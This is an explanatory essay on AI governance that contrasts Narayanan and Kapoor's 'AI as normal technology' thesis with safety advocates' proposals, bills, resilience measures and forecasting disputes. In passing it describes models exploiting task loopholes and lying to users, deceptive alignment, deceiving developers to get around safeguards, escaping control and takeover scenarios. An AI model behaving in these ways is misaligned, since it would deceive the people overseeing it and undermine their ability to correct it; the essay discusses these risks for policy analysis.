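# What "AI as normal technology" skeptics recommend, and where they agree with AI safety advocates

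## The two camps and what each wants to prevent

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out "AI as normal technology", a view of artificial intelligence and how governments should handle it. They hold that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, that its effects will take decades to unfold, and that people and institutions can keep it under control. Commentators usually contrast this view with that of AI safety advocates, who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and want policy to prevent one. The two camps still support some of the same laws, often for different reasons, and flatly disagree on others.

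### From *AI Snake Oil* to normal technology

Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, began as debunkers. They published the book *AI Snake Oil* in September 2024 and ran a newsletter of the same name. In *at a glance*, an index to their essays, they describe that project as calling out dubious and harmful applications already in use. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, who reviewed their work for Jotwell in June 2026, thought the title fitted only the half of the book that attacks the predictive software vendors sell to courts, employers and universities. The other half is fairly hopeful about the newer models behind chatbots, and Ohm found early versions of their later "normal technology" argument in the book's fifth chapter.

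The full argument appeared in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of imminent superintelligence. That September, Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after the essay because they were shifting their focus from present-day harms to the medium-term future. They explained the change in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), where they also announced a book for 2027.

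### The thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor present their view as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe today's AI as a tool and predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with large economic and social effects arriving slowly. They offer this as the median outcome but don't give probabilities. They recommend treating AI as something people can and should stay in control of, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough. Most safety advocates would probably accept the description but reject the prediction and the prescription.

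The prediction depends on separating four stages that popular accounts of AI treat as one. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Application, which "AI as Normal Technology" calls innovation, is the building of products that businesses and consumers can use. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the social process by which use spreads and organizations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit. Benefits and harms arise mainly when somebody deploys a system, so a sudden advance in invention need not produce equally sudden effects.

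"AI as Normal Technology" takes its main historical example, electricity, from the economic historian Paul A. David. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos were widespread, but their effect didn't show up in productivity statistics. The machines worked, but factory owners who installed them saw little gain in efficiency. The gains came when firms redesigned whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Firms in many industries had to learn this by experiment.

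Safety is a second reason AI is adopted slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool from the medical-records company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, information that would not yet exist when a hospital needed the warning. Failures like this, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that adoption would generally remain slow in high-consequence work.

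Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) disagree with that prediction. In *Load-Bearing*, a December paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, they say that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. Narayanan and Kapoor usually reply to claims of rapid adoption in risky fields by arguing that most of the uses are mundane. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they give the example of a survey in which most American doctors reported using AI. Those uses included transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This reply is weaker when AI is part of a utility's core functioning. But Pendleton and colleagues also recommend resilience, so people can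 support the policy that Narayanan and Kapoor derive from slow diffusion without believing that diffusion will be slow.

### "Normal" does not mean minor

The word "normal" has caused trouble. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, clarified that the pair had not called AI boring or unimportant. They have conceded that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but they kept "normal" to contrast their view with accounts that treat AI as an exception to history. They add that powerful technologies usually have social effects that nobody foresaw, and they count AI companions among the surprises so far. Some critics of AI still dislike the word. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objected to it in a November talk on AI in education. Ohm likes it because he thinks it puts the burden of proof on those who say the coming decades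 will be unlike anything before.

The thesis is also less skeptical of AI capabilities than its reputation suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They wrote in the guide that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept the thesis. This makes it rather hard to test, since most AI news doesn't count for or against it, though they do name the adoption rate of new applications as a measure to watch. They are fully skeptical of capabilities on the question of "superintelligence", which they consider incoherent in its usual form. They expect that in most real-world tasks AI will not meaningfully outperform people who are using AI.

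Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the safety camp about which of two steps to block. The first is that more capable AI might gain more power over the world, and the second is that more powerful AI might escape human control. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe them, those who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the first step. They therefore work on alignment, which means getting a system to act as its developer or user intends, so that even a powerful one would do no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead block the first step by limiting what each system can reach, auditing and monitoring it, and designing its actions so that people can reverse them.

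### Three families of safety proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, states safety advocates' fears starkly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues. The paper lists economic upheaval, war, engineered pathogens and police states among the risks of advanced AI. The researchers think humanity could probably survive all of these, but could not survive misaligned AI capable enough to disempower people permanently. Such an AI might cause human extinction to prevent rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that have no place for humans.

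Their argument starts with training, an automated process that sets billions of numerical weights. No one can read a model's goals from those weights or write new goals in by hand. Models already exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts to stop them. The camp extends beyond this one institute. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task. People who put the chance at 10% may well want different laws from people who are nearly certain of such an outcome.

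The mildest proposals would have developers test their models and disclose the results. A current example is the FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's duties for frontier developers, meaning companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and notify a Commerce Department official of critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would have to hire a licensed outside verifier.

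A second group of proposals would let the government keep a model off the market. Licensing would require developers to get an authority's approval before building or releasing a model, while a blocking power would let them proceed unless an authority intervened. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would create a blocking power, impose a duty of care on AI firms and override state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill comes closer to licensing, since it would require the most powerful developers to submit models for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

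One statute can belong to both families. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 90 days at a time if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates care a lot about how easily a government could use such a power. When a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic leaked in October 2026, Hashim (2026) objected in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, among other things, officials would first have to persuade a federal court.

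The most drastic proposals call for a halt. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports doing so. Scher and colleagues turned that demand into a draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would apply at a hundredth of the scale at which the FRONTIER Act starts requiring reports. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download, run and modify), took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow.

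Advocates of a halt differ over how long it should last. Scher and colleagues would lift theirs once developers can proceed safely, which they say might take decades. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill that would impose a permanent ban and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

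### Resilience, nonproliferation and no-regret policy

Narayanan and Kapoor sort policies differently, by whether they prepare society for harm or restrict who may have the technology. The first approach, resilience, means acting before harm occurs so that shocks are less likely to cause harm, and society can limit the damage and recover if they do. A shock might be the theft of a company's model or the release of an open-weight model with new offensive abilities. Against fraudulent email, for instance, resilience means better spam filters and safer browsers. Training a model to refuse to write persuasive messages helps little, because the model cannot tell whether a message will be used for marketing or fraud.

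Nonproliferation means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences to build models, export controls on chips and bans on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this approach with few exceptions, mainly because they think it cannot be enforced for long and would leave society dependent on a handful of companies.

They use a third term, "no regret", for policies worth having whichever forecast turns out right. Most policies in the first family qualify, and *AI as Normal Technology* calls better transparency "unconditionally helpful." Licensing is nonproliferation by definition. An emergency order against a single model is harder to classify, because it temporarily restricts one product without limiting who may build the next. A halt goes further than nonproliferation, since it would deny superintelligence to everyone, including the governments enforcing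 it. But enforcement would still rely on a very strict form of nonproliferation. The draft treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 top-grade AI chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility.

### The same law for different reasons

People with opposite forecasts about AI can support the same incident-reporting rule. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report the theft of model weights, a loss of control, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safeguards. A safety advocate could see a report of such deception as the first sign of the catastrophe they expect. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an important engineering problem, and they want incident data because so little exists. They point out that the public AI Incident Database relies on news stories and that researchers know remarkably little about how attackers actually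 use AI. The two camps would probably still disagree about whether a given report justified suspending the model.

Such coalitions can also form behind severe measures. Scher and colleagues expect some people who aren't worried about misalignment to support a halt because it would also guard against mass unemployment, misuse and conflict between states. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented the bill for such a ban as the work of leading progressives.

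The two camps' recommendations conflict over open-weight models. If AI is normal technology, releasing these models spreads power and helps defenders, but if superintelligence is coming, a release may make an uncontrollable system impossible to recall. Restrictions might contain a superintelligence, but they would concentrate the market in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this conflict and doubt that a compromise would work.

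### Why doubt is not a case for inaction

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in the guide that their view could count as skeptical only in Silicon Valley. They expect AI to bring the problems that earlier technologies brought under capitalism, including job losses in particular occupations, wider inequality, mass surveillance and a weaker press. They argue that if AI is normal, these problems matter far more than the catastrophic scenarios. They also expect companies to neglect safety wherever someone else bears the cost, as American steamboat, mining and meatpacking firms did until regulation made them bear it themselves.

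Inaction would also undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's own forecast that AI will spread slowly. AI spreads slowly through medicine partly because regulators and malpractice law slow it down, and a government that dismantled those controls could not count on the delay. Other skeptics want policy to do more. Ohm, who also does not expect a sudden catastrophe, complains that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too heavily on resilience, and wants policy to confront the concentration of money and power in a few technology companies.

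They also concede, in a footnote to the guide, that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems with ever less human involvement. They advise governments to allow for this by improving their readiness to change course, even while promoting competition and open models.

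## The 2025 essay's policy program

In the last part of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to reduce uncertainty about AI's risks, make society more resilient, and help AI's benefits spread. They don't offer a complete plan for governing AI, and they leave out military uses. Ohm pointed out in his Jotwell review that their argument also doesn't extend to laws against the harms of today's generative AI, such as deepfakes and misinformation.

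### Reducing uncertainty

The advice about uncertainty distinguishes risks that further research could settle from those it probably couldn't. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and the 2% reflected only the limits of their measurements. Further measurements settled the question. But if an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, more observation is unlikely to reveal whether one will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid and call it a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help establish whether it is.

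If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, even people who fear the worst should want more research. But the comparison with astronomy overstates what AI research can settle, because astronomers agreed on what to measure and how. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect the two AI camps to keep disagreeing and think expert consensus is unlikely. Research may therefore answer many smaller questions, such as how criminals use chatbots, without resolving whether a superintelligence would escape control.

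Narayanan and Kapoor announce five approaches to reducing uncertainty but give headings to only four. The fifth may be something they mention in passing, such as "adversarial collaborations", in which researchers with opposing views design a study together.

Narayanan and Kapoor first recommend funding more research on what happens outside the laboratory, including how attackers actually use AI. Current safety research focuses heavily on what harmful things a model can do. A test may show that a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, but not whether fraudsters had trouble writing one without AI. The AI Incident Database can't fill this gap because it relies on news reports, and journalists select which incidents to cover. Although they generally doubt that compromise between the camps would work, they make an exception for research funding, since a government can pay for research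 on both camps' questions.

Researchers can't learn some facts about AI use unless the law makes companies disclose them, so Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend "evidence-seeking policies" for monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. They cite, among other works, a 2020 executive order on AI in the federal government and their own earlier call for generative AI companies to publish transparency reports.

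Policymakers can also tell researchers which evidence would help them decide. The essay's example is "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks or older models. To measure it, a researcher might ask volunteers to plan a mock attack, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and compare the plans. A model that only repeats what is in a library poses little marginal risk, even if its answers look alarming. Narayanan and Kapoor report that policymakers and advisory bodies find this framework useful for comparing open-weight models with proprietary ones. The result depends heavily on the baseline, though. If researchers compare each model only with the one before it, they could find a small increase every time and overlook a large one over several years.

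Under the fourth heading, Narayanan and Kapoor propose judging every AI policy by the evidence it yields as well as its benefits and risks. This test doesn't always favor the policies they prefer. They note that open-weight models help independent researchers study risks, but that a company may find it easier to monitor the use of a proprietary model.

In July 2025, Narayanan and 19 other researchers made a similar case in *Science*. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2025) argued that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and suggested that policymakers could treat disagreement among experts as a prompt to speed up research. It also expressed more hope for consensus than the essay did. According to Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, the researchers expected agreement to be difficult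 but thought policymakers could create the conditions for serious attempts at it.

### Four ways to govern a technology

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on two legal scholars at Arizona State University for their case for resilience. In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens (2017) compared four ways to govern a new technology and classified each by whether it works before or after harm occurs and whether it is permissive or prohibitive.

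| Approach | When it works | Attitude to the technology | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permissive | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibitive | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
| Liability | After harm | Prohibitive | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | After harm | Permissive | Artificial intelligence |

Risk analysis means estimating a danger from scientific evidence and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It works fairly well for a new chemical, which scientists can test in advance. Where data are poor, the estimate depends on the analyst's assumptions. Marchant and Stevens cite estimates for dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic chemicals, that differed 1,600-fold despite using the same experimental evidence.

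Precaution means withholding permission under such uncertainty until somebody shows that the technology is safe. Marchant and Stevens think its main flaw is that it usually leaves out what people lose by going without the technology.

Liability makes whoever caused an injury pay for it, so it mostly addresses harms that have already happened. But the victim has to prove the cause. A person whose lungs were damaged by carbon nanotubes, a material many manufacturers use, would have to work out whose nanotubes they had inhaled. The damage might take decades to appear, and by then the company might no longer exist.

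Resilience means letting the technology go ahead while watching for trouble and preparing to limit the damage. For example, a software company may release an early version that it knows contains bugs and ask users to report them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this approach for AI because they think nobody can identify most of its risks before deployment. They consider liability better than the two approaches that act in advance, but worry that causation is uncertain and that liability could discourage development. Marchant and Stevens mostly use "resilience" to mean limiting harm after something fails, but Narayanan and Kapoor also include keeping shocks from causing harm at all.

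Whether the four-way scheme favors resilience for AI depends on a forecast. Marchant and Stevens chose AI as their example of resilience because they judged the dangers of superintelligence to be "diffuse and distant". They also wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. They put flu research under precaution for that reason, since a modified virus that escaped could cause an irreversible catastrophe. A safety advocate who expects superintelligence within a few years could accept the scheme and put AI under precaution too.

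Marchant and Stevens recommended a mix of all four approaches, with less precaution where strong resilience measures are in place. According to a summary from ASU Law, Marchant's law school, resilience measures "cannot and should not" entirely replace risk analysis and precaution. A government that has not yet built its defenses therefore has a weaker argument for relaxing precaution than one that has.

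Marchant and Stevens also list resilience tools that Narayanan and Kapoor's program lacks, including product recalls, emergency powers for regulators, and "kill switches" that disable a harmful system. Safety advocates would welcome some of these. The suspension power in the FRONTIER Act, for instance, closely resembles the emergency authority that Marchant and Stevens recommend. They argue that such powers can make regulators more permissive at the start. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, loses its authority over a genetically modified crop once it approves the crop for sale, which probably makes it too cautious before approval.

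### The four classes of resilience measures

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their measures into four classes. The broadest class protects the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and equitable labor markets. These policies would also help society through other shocks. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience is important against diffuse harms as well as catastrophes, a point the essay had not made clear.

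Another class builds the knowledge and institutions that other defenses need. It includes:

- research on AI risks
- transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems
- technical expertise in government
- international cooperation
- efforts to build trust within the AI community
- AI literacy

The third class contains more direct protections:

- early warning systems
- defenses against risks that researchers have already identified
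- incentives for defenders, such as software developers, to adopt AI
- duties to report adverse events
- legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers

Narayanan and Kapoor call all three classes "no regret" and hope that experts with very different beliefs can agree on them. The label fits most of the list. If a government required incident reports and AI then turned out to be harmless, it would have lost little beyond the time spent on paperwork. Encouraging defenders to adopt AI is less clearly safe. If AI systems can deceive the people who run them, as safety advocates fear, a utility that gives an AI system deep access to its network may add a new risk while removing old ones. A "no regret" policy can also be expensive. Making labor markets more equitable would cost a great deal and divide voters, whatever happens with AI.

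The fourth class would promote competition, partly through open model releases, and make AI widely available for defense. It would also spread oversight across several regulators, a principle known as polycentricity. Marchant and Stevens say the overseers could include state governments, insurers, auditors and industry groups. They argue that several semi-independent bodies can react to a mishap faster and more effectively. Narayanan and Kapoor would ideally have regulators compete with one another.

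Narayanan and Kapoor see self-driving cars as an encouraging precedent. Federal, state and local authorities shared the oversight, regulated lightly, set standards and gathered evidence. Cruise, which deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo and had a worse safety record, lost its license. Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why it fell behind. But the authorities had this power only because Cruise needed a license to operate, and the essay's list of resilience measures includes no comparable power over AI products.

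Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this last class might make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. They don't say what should trigger a change or who would decide. Some of the measures are also much easier to reverse than others. A legislature can merge two regulators or end a subsidy, but it can't undo the release of an open-weight model, so being ready to change course would help only if the government acted before a dangerous model was released.

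*Radical Optionality*, a 2026 proposal that also appears on the website of the legal institute LawAI, makes a fuller case for this kind of readiness from a less skeptical starting point. It assumes there is a real possibility, within ten years, of AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It also assumes profound uncertainty about what such AI could do, and calls for government capacity suited to a broad range of scenarios. People who think AI is abnormal can also support wide access for defenders. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that an abnormal technology makes it especially important not to slow down defenses while adversaries improve their attacks.

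Resilience now has support well beyond the skeptics. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) summarized the scientific evidence with help from more than 100 experts. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it gave societal resilience a critical role and called for stronger infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to new threats. RAND, an American research organization, argues that a country that manages AI's disruptions well could eventually outperform one that developed advanced AI first.

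The two camps still give resilience different weight. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international research agenda, devotes one of its four chapters to societal resilience and the other three to assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them. Narayanan and Kapoor support some of the work in those three areas but would make resilience the main defense against catastrophe.

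### Spreading the benefits

Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI's benefits to arrive automatically. Citing the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they say that countries differ greatly in how well they spread new technology through their economies, and that these differences strongly affect national power. In a slide presentation also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan wrote, "Promote diffusion, not innovation."

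Much of this program is investment in things that become more valuable as automation increases. Narayanan and Kapoor list AI literacy, workforce training, open government data and a reliable electricity grid. Companies will probably spend too little on these, because people who don't pay for them benefit too. They also want stronger safety nets and compensation for people who lose out to automation. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments consider taxing AI companies to fund journalism and the arts, which AI has already harmed.

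Regulation can speed up adoption by removing legal uncertainty. The US ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which helped people trust online transactions. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite small drones. It was often unclear how liability law applied to them until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules for the industry in 2016. The essay credits this clarity with a rapid rise in registered drones, certified pilots and uses across industries.

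The example doesn't separate the effect of the rules from other possible causes, such as cheaper drones, so it is better evidence that regulation and rapid adoption can coexist than that the rules caused the adoption. The rules gave operators more freedom but also required commercial pilots to hold a certificate.

Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar opportunity in journalism. News publishers can't negotiate as a group and are wary of AI companies, which have far more bargaining power. Mandatory negotiation under a regulator's supervision might protect publishers and bring more of their work into chatbots.

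They also warn against rules that slow useful adoption for little gain. A law that labels all hiring or insurance software "high-risk" would treat a program that reads scanned forms like one that rejects applicants. A law that classifies every decision as either automated or not would discourage firms from trying new forms of human oversight that fall in between.

Governments can also adopt AI too quickly or too slowly. New York City released a poorly tested chatbot that told businesses to break the law. But if a government waits too long, people ask commercial chatbots about taxes and welfare instead.

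Narayanan and Kapoor want to speed up adoption here, yet their forecast relies on slow adoption to give institutions time to adapt. They could reply that safety rules would stay in place for dangerous uses, since they consider the choice between regulation and diffusion a false one. But lawmakers would then have to tell dangerous uses from harmless ones, which can be hard, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own objection to "high-risk" labels shows.

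### What a legislature could enact

Several of these proposals specify a duty, a protection or a payment that a legislature could enact after settling the details, though none is a draft bill.

| Measure | What a law could do | Details to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event reporting | Make companies report harms | Which events count, who receives the reports, and the deadline |
| Transparency | Make developers of high-stakes systems publish information | Which systems and what information |
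| Protection for researchers and whistleblowers | Bar lawsuits or retaliation | Who qualifies |
| Research, training, open data and the grid | Provide money | How much and for whom |
| Support for journalism and the arts | Tax AI companies | The rate and what to tax |
| Deals between publishers and AI companies | Require supervised negotiation | Who must take part, and what happens if talks fail |

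Whether an incident-reporting law works can depend on its details. The European Union's AI Act already requires companies to report certain incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds key limitations in that requirement. The institute warns that serious incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind.

Other items are only aims. No statute can order trust among AI researchers or a healthy free press into existence. International cooperation and equitable labor markets could each involve dozens of different laws, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't choose among them. Their call to be ready to change course is equally vague, but Marchant and Stevens describe two devices that could make it concrete. A law can require a regulator to review its program every few years, or it can include a sunset clause, which ends the program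 automatically unless the government renews it.

By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were frustrated with the lack of progress. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they wrote that resilience requires the government to pass laws, provide funding and coordinate many agencies. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and safe harbors (legal protection for researchers who test AI in good faith), where the two camps agree. They blamed this on the federal government, where too many people can block a decision and it is easier to act against a few AI companies than to prepare all of society.

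They also wrote that resilience does not impose costs on AI companies. That is true of public spending on measures such as computer security in hospitals, but not of reporting duties, transparency requirements or a tax to support journalism. AI companies therefore have a reason to resist some of the measures closest to being ready for legislation.

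## Why the skeptics prefer measures that suit any forecast, and the replies

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer "no regret" measures because of how they think governments should choose when experts disagree. They expect the two camps to go on disagreeing. They also think nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, so officials can't settle the dispute by weighing expected harms against benefits. They conclude that governments should prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the beliefs behind them prove false, and should avoid restricting people's freedom for reasons that others can reasonably reject. Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument, though some recommend many of the same policies.

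### Two camps that don't converge

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a safety camp with old intellectual roots and an opposition that formed only in 2024, during the debate over a California AI safety bill. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome attempts to make the argument less hostile, but they expect the camps to remain divided because they disagree about what counts as evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that people from the other camp often ask them what the world will look like in 2027. When they answer that it will look much like 2025, their questioners ask about 2035 or 2045 and treat the lack of a concrete scenario as a flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor think writing such scenarios makes sense only to people who already hold the other view.

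A forecasting tournament supports their pessimism. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with special skill and training in prediction). Participants spent months trying to persuade one another about threats to human survival. Few changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. A follow-up study traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

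Opinions do change on narrower questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) found that forecasts of advanced AI had shifted to earlier dates and that the gap between optimistic and pessimistic projections had narrowed. But people who agree on when a powerful system will arrive can still disagree about whether it would escape control.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group doubts that the two camps' policies conflict as sharply as the essay suggests. It does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving large companies alone, and it expects those companies to build something dangerous first. It thinks rules for the companies would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment, and it calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe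 75% allies". In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor returned the goodwill but wrote that the reply "mostly talks past us" and declined to answer it point by point.

### Where a probability could come from

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an official who restricts people's freedom because of a forecast has to be able to explain the forecast to them. One way to justify a probability is to count similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. A car insurer can do this with the accident records of similar drivers. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

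A forecaster can also work from a model of how the event would happen. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises, so they can estimate the frequency of impacts larger than any they have observed. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must match the human brain. Even if they are right, the estimate doesn't help predict whether people would keep control.

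Without a reference class or a model, forecasters have to rely on judgment, and their judgments differ enormously. The tournament produced these estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

A worried AI expert and an unworried superforecaster therefore differed by a factor of at least 100.

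A government might try to get around this by trusting whoever has the best record on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why that fails for rare events. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and a second does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would rate a one-in-a-million catastrophe ten thousand times too likely. But if the events used to score them have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two forecasters differ on only about one event in a hundred, and each difference barely affects their scores.

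The second forecaster's floor, ε, is 0.01. Averaged over all events, the error worsens the score by on the order of ε² under the logarithmic score and ε³ under the Brier score, two standard ways to grade forecasts. Luck makes the average score vary by roughly √(0.1/N), where N is the number of forecasts. Distinguishing the error from luck therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) under the logarithmic score, or 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) under the Brier score.

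The logarithmic score heavily penalizes forecasters who give a low probability to an event that then happens, and the penalty is infinite if they gave it no chance. Anyone unsure of the right number therefore has a reason to report a high one. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting or AI safety research. They set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because nobody was using low estimates to justify restrictions.

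The AI Futures Project objects that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this standard to their own worries. For example, they want governments to act against the erosion of social trust, though nobody has a precise model of how AI will affect that trust. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this in the 2024 essay, where they demand a solid justification mainly for burdensome policies that restrict people. They are willing to use forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects when the stakes are lower. By that reasoning, a plausible guess could justify funding journalism but not banning open models.

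### Why they call catastrophic misalignment speculative

Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment with the asteroid YR4 because the usual arguments for it rest on assumptions that researchers can check. Their example is the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI told to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes the order literally, gains power because power helps it make more, and eventually uses up the resources that people need to live. They reply that no organization would give a system so much power before it had done well at smaller jobs. If a robot sent to buy paperclips "as quickly as possible" ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

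A more cunning system might behave well in small jobs and act against people later, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Leading models have already shown some deception. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can manage this by examining a model's internals, using other AI to detect deception, and keeping further defenses outside the model.

Their opponents doubt that companies are so careful. The AI Futures Project points to X, whose built-in chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update in 2025. X briefly took the chatbot down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This shows that a large company may skip obvious tests, although a chatbot that answers questions has far less power than a system that runs an electrical grid. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* adds that the US armed forces already use AI widely. Narayanan and Kapoor's account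 of cautious adoption doesn't cover military AI, one of the most dangerous uses.

The AI Futures Project also calls the distinction between speculative and other risks incoherent. Someone who knew the whole future would put any risk at 0% or 100%, including nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor use as their example of a risk that isn't speculative. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is harder to forecast but considers this a difference of degree. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise wrote in 2024 that the lack of a reference class for AI was a matter of degree. The two sides disagree about when an estimate is too weak to act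 on.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology* accepts the distinction for the sake of argument but groups AI with nuclear war rather than asteroids, because one better measurement can settle where an asteroid will go, while the outcome of AI depends on billions of decisions about how to use it, some of them by people who mean harm. This objection is right about part of the risk. Laboratories can investigate whether a certain training method produces deceptive models, but predicting whether some company will deploy one anyway, under pressure from a rival, is much more like predicting whether a war will start.

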